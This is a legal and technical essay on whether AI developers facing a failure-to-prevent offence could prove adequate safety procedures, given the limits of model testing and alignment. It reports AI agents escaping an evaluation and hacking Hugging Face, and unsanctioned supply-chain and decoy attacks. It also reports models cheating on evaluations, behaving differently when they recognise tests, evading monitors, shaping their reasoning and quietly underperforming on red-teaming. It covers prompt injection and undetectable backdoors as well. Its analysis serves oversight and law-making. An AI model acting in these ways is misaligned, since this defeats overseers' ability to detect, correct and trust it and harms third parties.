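# Whether any safety procedures can be adequate when AI alignment methods cannot guarantee safe behaviour

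## The offence, the defence and the problem

A company commits a failure-to-prevent offence when it does not prevent someone acting for it from committing a specified wrong. The prosecution need not show that any manager intended the wrong or knew of it. Under the procedures defence, the company escapes conviction if it proves that it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent such wrongs. The United Kingdom created the first offence of this type for bribery in 2010 and later added others for facilitating tax evasion and for fraud. Australia created one for foreign bribery in 2024.

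In November 2026 the Australian government agreed to consider a similar offence for companies that develop artificial intelligence. A developer would be liable if its AI model engaged in harmful conduct and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models at the time) use alignment methods, which are training and checking techniques meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. No known method can verify a frontier model's disposition, meaning what it would do across all the situations it could meet, including those that nobody has tested. This creates a difficulty that the older offences do not have, because if nobody can show that a model is safe, it is not obvious what a developer would have to prove to show that its safety procedures were adequate.

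### How the offence works

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. A company has no mind, so the law has to attribute a person's state of mind to it. Darryl Slabe, a lawyer who researches AI liability, describes the two main ways of doing this in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). American law holds a company responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit, while English law requires the person who acted to be a senior manager acting within their authority. The English approach works badly for large firms, because the person who pays a bribe is usually some way down the hierarchy and the people at the top can often say truthfully that they knew nothing about it. A failure-to-prevent offence removes the need to find a guilty senior manager, because the crime is the company's own failure to prevent the wrongdoing.

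Suppose a British engineering firm's agent abroad pays an official to award the firm a contract. To convict the firm under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, the prosecution first has to prove that the payment was a bribe of a kind that the Act prohibits, whether or not anyone has prosecuted the agent. It must then prove that the agent was "associated" with the firm, which means performing services for it or on its behalf, and meant the bribe to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the firm. The prosecution does not have to prove anything else, including what the board knew. The firm is then guilty unless it makes out the defence, using evidence of measures such as risk assessments, the vetting of agents, staff training and controls on payments.

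In an ordinary criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant need prove nothing. The procedures defence reverses the burden on one issue, requiring the company to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures were good enough. Courts do not reason in percentages, but suppose for illustration that at the end of the trial the court thinks it 40 per cent likely that the procedures were good enough. The company would be acquitted if the prosecution had to prove the opposite beyond reasonable doubt, but with the burden reversed it is convicted. Gaps in the evidence therefore count against the company. Slabe summarises the usual justification as "The onus sits where the evidence sits", since the company holds the records and knows how it ran its business.

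The table compares four of the existing offences. They differ in their triggers, in their links to the company and, most importantly for AI, in how they word the defence. (Section 46 of the Criminal Finances Act 2017 adds a companion offence for foreign tax evasion.)

| Offence | Triggering wrong | Link to the company | What the company must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery Act 2010, s 7 (UK) | Bribery | An associated person bribes, intending to win or keep business or a business advantage for the company | It had "adequate procedures designed to prevent" associated persons from bribing |
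| Criminal Finances Act 2017, s 45 (UK) | Criminally helping another person to evade UK tax | The helper acts as the company's employee, agent or service provider; no intent to benefit the company is necessary | It had the prevention procedures that it was "reasonable in all the circumstances" to expect, or it was not reasonable to expect any |
| Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, s 199 (UK) | One of a list of fraud offences | An associate of a large organisation intends to benefit it, or certain people to whom the associate provides services on its behalf | The same two alternatives as in the 2017 Act |
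| Criminal Code, s 70.5A (Australia) | Bribery of a foreign public official | An associate acts for the company's profit or gain | It had "adequate procedures designed to prevent" such bribery by its associates |

On their face, the two formulas set different tests. "Adequate" naturally means adequate for the procedures' task, which was to prevent the wrong. "Reasonable in all the circumstances" depends on what one could fairly expect of this company in its position. The later British statutes also acquit a company that could not reasonably have been expected to have any procedures at all. That makes sense for a business with almost no exposure to the risk. If the same rule were applied to AI unchanged, a developer could argue that nobody could reasonably expect it to try to control a frontier model, since nothing does so reliably. A court would be unlikely to accept this argument from a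 company that chose to build the model, but a drafter who copied the 2023 wording would have to deal with it.

### The proposals for AI

The Australian proposal came from a rapid review that the government commissioned after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that on 10 November 2026 the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but did not publish the full report. One recommendation is that agencies "consider options to reform the criminal law to improve AI safety". Parliament could attach criminal penalties to "egregious regulatory non-compliance", or it could create a standalone failure-to-prevent offence, which would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company responsible for developing it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".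 The blog Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) identifies this as Recommendation 8 and notes that the two options are joined by "and/or". The Attorney-General's Department is to do the work in consultation with other agencies, including the federal police and Home Affairs.

Accepting a recommendation to consider options does not commit the government to legislate. Some press coverage blurred this distinction. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* said the review had recommended that the government create the offence. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke more loosely of reform "in cases of serious misconduct", according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and the Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be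 able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Burke's remark fits a failure-to-prevent offence well, since ignorance would be no defence, but it leaves open what defence a developer would have.

The recommendation also leaves open who would bear the burden of proof. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a defendant bears a full burden of proof only where the statute expressly imposes one, as section 70.5A does for foreign bribery. The recommendation describes the failure to take reasonable steps as part of the offence, so if Parliament enacted it in that form and added nothing about the burden, the prosecution would have to prove that failure beyond reasonable doubt. Michael Duffy of Monash University, quoted in Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, foresaw "problems of proof, working out if harms were foreseeable and proving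 fault". Reversing the burden would shift much of that difficulty to the company, but the underlying questions would be no easier to answer.

The other option, penalties for egregious non-compliance, need not depend on any harm. The penalties would apply to breaches of duties that the government plans to impose through new AI Standards legislation. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's account of the announcement, lists six: security controls throughout development and deployment, identification and management of serious risks, independent evaluation of models, rapid notification of incidents, published safety frameworks, and adaptation as standards change. A developer could breach one of these duties without its model hurting anyone, or comply with all of them and still have a model that causes serious harm. Ed Santow of the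 University of Technology Sydney told Dynamic Business that civil penalties would be "much more useful" than criminal ones. He compared them to workplace safety law, under which an employer that behaves unreasonably pays a civil penalty and one that is reckless about safety may face prosecution. Under that scheme, a developer that was unreasonable but not reckless would pay a penalty without being convicted, whereas a failure-to-prevent offence would convict it.

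There is no draft bill yet. The government expects to bring the AI Standards legislation to Parliament in 2027. According to Piper Alderman, the unsettled matters include the definition of a frontier AI company, the meaning of "serious risk" and the size of the penalties. A joint parliamentary committee has since delivered its final report, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises them. They include placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the laboratories and barring regulators from penalising companies on the basis of certain information the companies must report. The summary does not mention a failure-to-prevent offence. If Parliament adopted both the offence and the reporting rule, it would have to decide whether the rule's protection also covers criminal trials, where a company's incident reports might be the best evidence about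 its precautions.

In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) names a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm as one of five approaches that the country may need together. Such a duty could be enforced through civil law alone, so proposing one is not the same as proposing a criminal offence.

Slabe's design is the most worked-out version of the offence. He wrote it in August 2026, before the Australian review reported, and addressed it to the United States Congress. His model is the British fraud offence, from which he keeps the reversed burden and removes most of the rest. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

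1. Conduct by an AI system caused harm above a threshold that the statute sets. The system need not have known or intended anything.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes putting it to use inside the company as well as releasing it to the public.

The company would then avoid conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. Slabe calls this "a negligence offence with the onus of persuasion reversed". He expects few convictions. The offence is meant to change how the industry treats risk, and any prosecution would amount to a public trial of the company's safeguards.

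His second element is narrower than the Australian wording in one respect, since it requires deployment as well as development, but his broad definition of deployment closes most of that gap. It would cover the incident that prompted the article, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and hacked the company Hugging Face, although OpenAI had not released them. Slabe also argues that American law can accommodate an offence structured this way. The Supreme Court has let company officers be convicted without proof that they had committed the violation themselves or known of it, first in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and later in *United States v. Park* (1975), though it allowed an officer to plead that he was powerless to prevent it. He acknowledges that those cases concerned individuals. For companies, he points to the federal crime of wilfully failing to maintain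 an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, which lay behind TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. That crime is a weaker precedent because it requires wilfulness, while his offence requires no such mental element.

### When the wrongdoer is a model

When a model takes the employee's place, there is no underlying crime. A bribe or a fraud is already wrongful before anyone asks about the company, and the person who committed it had a guilty mind. A model is not a legal person and cannot commit an offence, so Slabe ties his offence to harm instead. This spares the prosecution from having to fit a model's conduct to the elements of a crime written for humans. But the trigger no longer separates wrongful events from unlucky ones, so that task falls almost entirely to the defence. A vague defence is tolerable in the Bribery Act, where the trigger is already a crime, but in an AI offence it would leave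 no clear line between a criminal developer and an unfortunate one.

Anti-bribery procedures also work differently from AI safety procedures. A company's anti-bribery rules address someone who can understand them, who probably has scruples, and who could lose a job or go to prison. Training reminds employees of the rules, and audits raise the chance of getting caught. These measures do not guarantee honesty, but they act on motives that employers and courts understand fairly well from long experience. A developer cannot rely on a model fearing dismissal or prison. It trains the model by adjusting internal parameters until the behaviour it can observe looks right, and then has to infer how the model will behave elsewhere. An employer who hires a dishonest agent can say that someone else formed the agent's character. The developer produced the model's disposition itself, which seems to make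 it more responsible for the result, even though it cannot inspect that disposition.

Scale also matters, because one corrupt agent pays one set of bribes, while a developer may run thousands of copies of a model with the same disposition. Slabe reports that around 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board in the Hugging Face incident, and around 700 joined the attack. A failure rate that a firm could tolerate among its sales staff may be far too high for a model if its copies fail together.

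Some procedures carry over to AI. A bank that requires two signatures on a large payment is protected even if one signatory is dishonest, and a developer can likewise restrict a model's access, monitor what it does and shut it down. These controls do not depend on knowing the model's disposition, at least as long as they work. Any argument that adequate procedures are impossible for AI has to cover these controls as well as alignment methods.

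The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, as Slabe describes his view, would remove the question of procedures by counting an AI's conduct as the conduct of the firm that controls it and benefits from it, in effect treating the AI as an employee under existing American doctrine. Courts would infer the necessary mental state from patterns of injurious conduct. Slabe objects that such a pattern may be hard to prove, and that the quality of a firm's safeguards would have no bearing on its guilt. He wants a procedures defence because of the second objection, so the strength of that objection depends largely on whether such a defence can work.

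### The argument that the defence cannot work

The problem can be set out as an argument with three premises.

1. When a model causes the specified harm, a court must convict the developer unless the developer proves that its procedures were adequate.
2. Procedures are adequate only if they give assurance, meaning well-founded confidence, that the model will not cause the harm.
3. No known method gives that assurance for a frontier model.
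4. Therefore either the defence is empty, because no developer could ever make it out, or "adequate" means something weaker than premise 2 claims.

Whether premise 1 holds depends on how the offence is drafted. It holds for Slabe's offence, with "reasonable" in place of "adequate", and it would hold for an Australian offence that reversed the burden of proof. If the prosecution had to prove that the developer's steps were unreasonable, uncertainty about the model would favour the developer and the argument would be much weaker. Premise 3 is a claim about the current state of the science, and the argument needs it to be true of containment and monitoring as well as training and testing.

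Premise 2 requires that the developer had good grounds, at the time, for expecting the harm not to occur. It is the easiest premise to doubt, because a company needs the procedures defence only after the wrong has happened, when its procedures have already failed at least once. If adequate procedures had to be infallible, nobody could use the defence in the Bribery Act. But an expectation can be well founded and still turn out wrong, as when an engineer has good reason to trust a bridge that later falls down. A reader could fairly think that procedures without such grounds were never "adequate" to their task.

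If premise 2 is right, every developer whose model causes the harm would be convicted, however careful the developer was, and Slabe's assurance that a responsible laboratory "would have little to worry about" would be false. If "adequate" means something weaker, a developer could go ahead knowing that its model might do serious damage and still be acquitted by showing that it took good precautions. That may be the right result, but the statute would have to specify how good the precautions must be and how much residual risk a developer may impose on other people.

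Both the Australian recommendation and Slabe's design use the word "reasonable", which points towards the weaker reading. It does not settle the matter, because a developer can always prevent the harm by not deploying the model, or by not building it. A developer who pleads that nobody could have done more means that nobody could have done more while still going ahead. Whether going ahead was itself reasonable rarely comes up under existing failure-to-prevent offences, since nobody thinks an engineering firm should close down because one of its agents might pay a bribe.

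Lawmakers could answer the question directly in at least three ways. They could accept best available practice, meaning the most protective precautions any developer could take at the time, as adequate however much risk remains. They could impose strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes however careful it was, as American tort law does for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Or they could forbid deployment until the developer has shown, to a stated standard, that the model is safe.

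## What testing and alignment methods can show about a model

Which of these answers makes sense depends partly on what a developer can find out about its model before releasing it. The strongest assurance it could offer is a guarantee, a proof that the model will not cause the specified harm under stated conditions. It could instead offer a measured failure rate with a margin of error, such as "at most one harmful act per million tasks, with 95 per cent confidence". Failing that, it could offer the reasoned judgement of experts who have reviewed the test results, training methods and safeguards and concluded that the model is safe enough, although they cannot derive that conclusion by calculation.

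No developer can guarantee that a frontier model will behave safely. Developers measure failure rates in behavioural evaluations, which test what a model does in chosen situations. It takes judgement to decide whether the same rates will hold for everything users do with the model.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests in which its model could do serious harm, and the model does none. If the true failure rate is p per task and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

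(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For 10,000 tests, the upper bound is 0.0003, or three failures per 10,000 tasks. At that rate, ten million uses would produce 3,000 failures.

The true failure rate could be zero. But a model with a failure rate just below the bound would have more than a one in twenty chance of passing every test, so the clean record cannot rule out such a model. To lower the bound to one failure in ten million uses, the developer would need 30 million clean tests. To lower it to one failure across all customer use, the developer would need about three times as many clean tests as there will be uses, which is a very large number for a popular model.

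OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September, describes a replay of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had earlier given to coding agents. Another AI model graded Astra's conduct and flagged 34 cases as serious or worse. "Serious" means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 such flags on the same tasks. If Astra's rate held over ten million tasks, there would be about 6,300 serious cases. Neither model received a flag in the top category, which covers misbehaviour that forms part of a wider plan. By the 3/n rule, that result is still compatible with about 550 such cases in ten million tasks. The comparison between the models is more trustworthy than either absolute number, because both models were given the same tasks and graded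 by the same model.

Software engineers encountered this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered programs that control aircraft or reactors, using the example of a required failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours. A program that met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years. Even then, the test would have produced only one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

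Repairing faults as they turn up and extrapolating from the improvement is not a practical way to demonstrate extremely high reliability. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. On the fitted trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target reliability, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that can be claimed with scientific justification as "relatively modest". The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

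AI developers can run tests faster than aircraft engineers can. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 months. AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so they can carry out a few million tests. But people cannot read millions of transcripts to decide whether the model behaved well, so developers use other models to judge them, and those models also make mistakes.

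### Why test results do not carry over to use

These calculations assume that tests are independent and drawn from the conditions of real use, and neither is true for frontier models. Ten thousand tests that vary the names and files in one simulated office may all pass for the same reason, and would then provide little more information than a handful of tests. Failures in use also cluster, because copies of a model can fail together, so a developer with a low average failure rate could still have many failures at once.

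The tests also have to resemble real use, which keeps changing as people connect models to new tools and give them longer tasks. Some users look for inputs that make the model fail. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of such attacks in its internal evaluation. On a different, carefully selected set from the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5 per cent of cases. Both results are better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but they give very different impressions of how often prompt injection works on Astra.

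OpenAI tested whether its models would attack a system that they had no permission to attack. It gave them the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a decoy, an off-limits system that offered an easier route to an answer. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4 per cent of cases, but Astra never did. OpenAI created the test after the Hugging Face incident and says that it did not train Astra on such decoys, although it did penalise cheating in other tasks.

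The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite ranking in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI gave models a difficult hacking challenge in which someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other language models simulated everything outside the agent, so nobody was at risk, and AISI switched off the filters that would normally block such activity. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed one without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

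Astra was the much safer model in OpenAI's test and the much more dangerous one in AISI's, although both tests measured whether a model stuck on a hard hacking problem would attack something off limits. The wording of the instructions also affected the results. The system card gives lower counts from AISI's testing than the later figure of 29.2 per cent: 60 out of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was in bounds, and 2 out of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Each figure is the model's failure rate in only one setting, and a developer cannot list all the settings its customers will create.

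Tests are better at revealing danger than at establishing safety, because a single attack proves that a model will attack in some circumstances. When AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in its hacking evaluations, all five cheated, in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of runs according to The Decoder. A single success can likewise prove that a model has a dangerous ability. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how both models broke into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. A regulator can rely on that result, but would learn much less from a failed attempt, since the model might have succeeded with more time or better tools.

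The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reaches a similar general assessment. It describes a gap between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in practice. It also finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

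### Evaluation awareness

More testing does not help if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions during it. The cars passed, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because developers can only reward good behaviour in situations they observe.

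Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from the testing company Apollo Research and from OpenAI, examined its effects in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models to reason from written principles against deception, then counted covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, across 26 evaluations. The rate for o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often mentioned that they were being tested, and when the researchers manipulated this belief, covert actions decreased with more awareness and increased with less. The researchers therefore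 could not rule out that the training had partly taught the models to behave well in tests.

Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated more often than that of earlier OpenAI models. Apollo tested a near-final version for three days in six environments and found such mentions in 41.1 per cent of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the second-highest setting was 27.7 per cent. Astra's behaviour in the same tests was mostly good. In one simulated research task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being evaluated and the testing period was so short.

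OpenAI's best reply comes from replaying its staff's coding tasks, which look more like ordinary work than an artificial scenario does. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in only 9.6 per cent of those cases. When OpenAI excluded all cases where either model showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is decent evidence of a real improvement, but it is not conclusive, because OpenAI could exclude only the cases where a model put its awareness into words.

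Models do not always say when they think they are being tested. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic reports that verbalized evaluation awareness was significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and mentions "concerning hints" of it in Claude Opus 4.8. All three models did well on most of the company's alignment measures. If researchers can count only some of this awareness, they do not know how far to discount those results.

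Improving a test's disguise is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity despite countermeasures.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered in its reasoning whether AISI's hacking scenario was a simulation, and was sometimes correct. If it attacked only targets it had identified as fake, the 29.2 per cent figure would overstate the danger to real ones. AISI acknowledged this and began follow-up experiments. But a model can be wrong about what is fake, and AISI notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before acting out of bounds. AISI had also had an incident of its own before it published its findings on Astra. It disclosed that in 10 of 122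 runs of one hacking challenge, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued.

### What a model's reasoning and internal workings reveal

If behaviour in tests is not enough, a developer can try to find out why the model behaves as it does. The easiest way is to read the model's chain of thought, which has been valuable because a model that plans something forbidden often writes the plan down. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the information it has, including the chain of thought.

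OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. The findings show what Astra can do when instructed, but do not establish that it is inclined to do so.

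The system card also reports how well models control the form of their reasoning when asked to, for instance by avoiding certain words. For reasoning texts of roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments), compliance rose steeply over two generations, from 1.7 per cent of cases for GPT-5.5 to 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra. Readers have less reason to treat reasoning text as a faithful record if the model can shape it at will. OpenAI writes that if the trend continues, it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its current monitors.

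Monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning do much better. In one set of tests, Astra almost never succeeded at hidden sabotage when a sensitive monitor saw the full record. But the system that OpenAI runs in practice did not always give such cases the top priority, which would have alerted its security team. Fortune (2026) reported that some outside experts were more worried about future models. They feared that Astra's design, which passes information repeatedly through the same parts of the network, would encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. OpenAI says it is quite confident that this design did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning.

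Interpretability researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as deception, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This can reveal things that the model never writes. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that when Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it internally represented those actions as transgressions, which makes it hard to attribute the behaviour to simple misunderstanding. Interpretability can also help with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests, according to its 2025 system card.

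Interpretability methods cannot yet produce a complete inventory of a model's tendencies. Researchers find the patterns they look for or happen to notice, and they cannot confirm that nothing important remains. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the internal steps of an Anthropic model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An explanation of one answer also gives little information about the millions of others a model may produce. A developer therefore learns much more from finding a pattern for deception than from finding none.

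### Impossibility theorems and formal proof

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program will never do a certain thing, which would be a full guarantee. People who doubt that this could ever work for AI often cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

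Rice's theorem is about methods that must work for every possible program, so it leaves open whether someone can verify a particular program, especially one written with verification in mind. Engineers have proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, behaves as its specification requires. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved narrow properties of small neural networks, with 300 artificial neurons each, for aircraft collision avoidance.

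Checking every possible input to a language model is possible in principle, since each response is a finite calculation, but not in practice. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of only 100 tokens. Other methods avoid checking inputs one by one, but nobody has made them work for a frontier model on a property as broad as causing no serious harm. Nobody has a mathematical definition of that property either. Whether an email containing a password is a routine message to a colleague or a theft depends on facts about the world that do not appear in the network.

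Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the output, to any model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who only queries the model cannot find a single input on which it differs from the clean version using any feasible amount of computing. For certain simpler learning methods, even someone with full access to the model's internals could not detect the backdoor.

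This result shows that outside testing, however thorough, cannot always expose a dangerous model. It does not show that ordinary training produces such backdoors, since the construction requires someone to plant one deliberately. The stronger version also does not cover how companies train frontier models. A developer that controls its own training has evidence that an outside tester lacks. Some of the same researchers later showed that, in certain settings, one can remove a backdoor's effect without first detecting the backdoor.

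Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues propose a way round these difficulties in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They would build systems that must supply checkable work, rather than try to verify an arbitrary network after it has been trained. Their design has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the actions meet the specification. The system might be an opaque neural network, but it could act only on plans that came with a valid proof. Rice's theorem does not rule out this design, because the verifier may reject any plan it cannot check.

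The guarantee then depends on how accurate the model of the world is. For an electricity grid, engineers can write down most of the relevant physics. For an assistant that sends emails and negotiates with strangers, someone would have to model how people react, and if that model were wrong, a valid proof would not show that the assistant was safe. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the approach with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which began with bounded applications like the grid. No published proof covers the general behaviour of a frontier model. The programme has shown how guarantees might become possible for some systems, but a developer who wanted one today would have to build something much narrower than a general-purpose assistant.

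### Judging a model on incomplete evidence

Developers must therefore rely on judgement, which they can support with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular context. AISI has helped to develop this approach. A developer could argue that its model seems well aligned, that a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) limits what it can reach, and that monitors will catch most problems. The argument is strongest where it relies on limited access, which protects people whether or not the model is aligned. AISI suggests that sandboxes and monitoring may be necessary to prevent harm from Astra, but it warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

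Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and a monitor misses one in 100 cases of misbehaviour in the developer's tests. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected case per 100,000 tasks, which is right only if the monitor is no worse at catching the model's actual misbehaviour than at catching the test cases. Butler and Finelli rejected a similar shortcut in conventional software, where engineers had hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. There is even less reason to expect independence if the monitor comes from the same company as the model and learned from much of the same data.

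OpenAI made such a judgement when it released Astra. The company had found that the model's reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor. It went ahead because its alignment tests, taken together, showed that Astra was more likely to respect safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also extended its monitoring to outside customers' use of Astra with tools. The test results are a reason to prefer Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol, but a weaker reason to think Astra is safe, because GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoy in more than half of OpenAI's hardest cases.

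Before the release, AISI had also looked for signs that Astra would sabotage AI safety research. It found none, but warned that its evaluations covered only a narrow range of behaviour. In November, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI had found the model underperforming on safety research such as red-teaming (attacking a system to expose its weaknesses). OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this underperformance, and the model had been on the market for two months.

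## Whether adequacy requires assurance of safety

When British law requires people to take precautions, courts usually ask whether those precautions were good enough for the risk as it appeared before the harm occurred. They do not normally require assurance of safety, but the argument that the procedures defence cannot work for AI depends on that requirement. Even under the usual test, though, an AI developer may not know enough about the risk to prove that its precautions were good enough.

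### Judging precautions before the event

When Parliament created the bribery offence, it required the government to publish guidance on prevention procedures. The Ministry of Justice's *The Bribery Act 2010 Guidance* (2011) accepts that no procedures can detect and prevent all bribery. It gives this as a reason for having the defence, because the Act does not aim to bring the full force of the criminal law against a well-run company over an isolated bribe. Procedures should be proportionate to the risk, and their adequacy depends partly on how much control the company has over the person who pays the bribe. A company needs no procedures for an associate it has properly concluded poses no risk, but it needs much more for an agent who negotiates with foreign officials.

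On this reading, "adequate" means roughly "reasonable", the word Parliament chose for the later fraud offence. Under the Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), a company must prove that its procedures were reasonable at the time of the fraud. The Home Office acknowledges that nobody can anticipate every fraud risk. It recommends that people who did not write the prevention plan test it, and that the company then assess the residual risk "qualitatively", which means it need not put a number on the risk.

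The Home Office is stricter about how a company reaches its decisions. Having no risk assessment will rarely be reasonable, and a company that decides against a precaution should record the decision and who authorised it. A company can follow the guidance strictly and still lose its defence if it ignored a risk unique to its business.

Neither document binds a court, and both concern human wrongdoers. Some of their reasoning would still count against an AI developer. The developer trains the model and often runs it on its own servers, so it has more control over the model than a firm has over a distant sales agent. "Isolated incident" is also a poor description of hundreds of copies of a model failing together.

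### Hidden dangers in mines and factories

Courts have long had to decide what employers should do about hidden dangers. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), rock with a hidden defect fell from the side of an underground roadway and killed a timberman. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides secure, and the owner was liable unless it proved that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said the test weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner succeeds if it shows a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant by comparison.

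The Coal Board lost because it could not prove that installing supports would have been out of proportion to the risk. Its officials had never considered whether they could support this roadway, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial supports, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from the advice organisation CASCAIDr. The Board's mistake was this omission rather than its failure to find the defect, since supports hold up rock whether or not anyone knows that it is defective.

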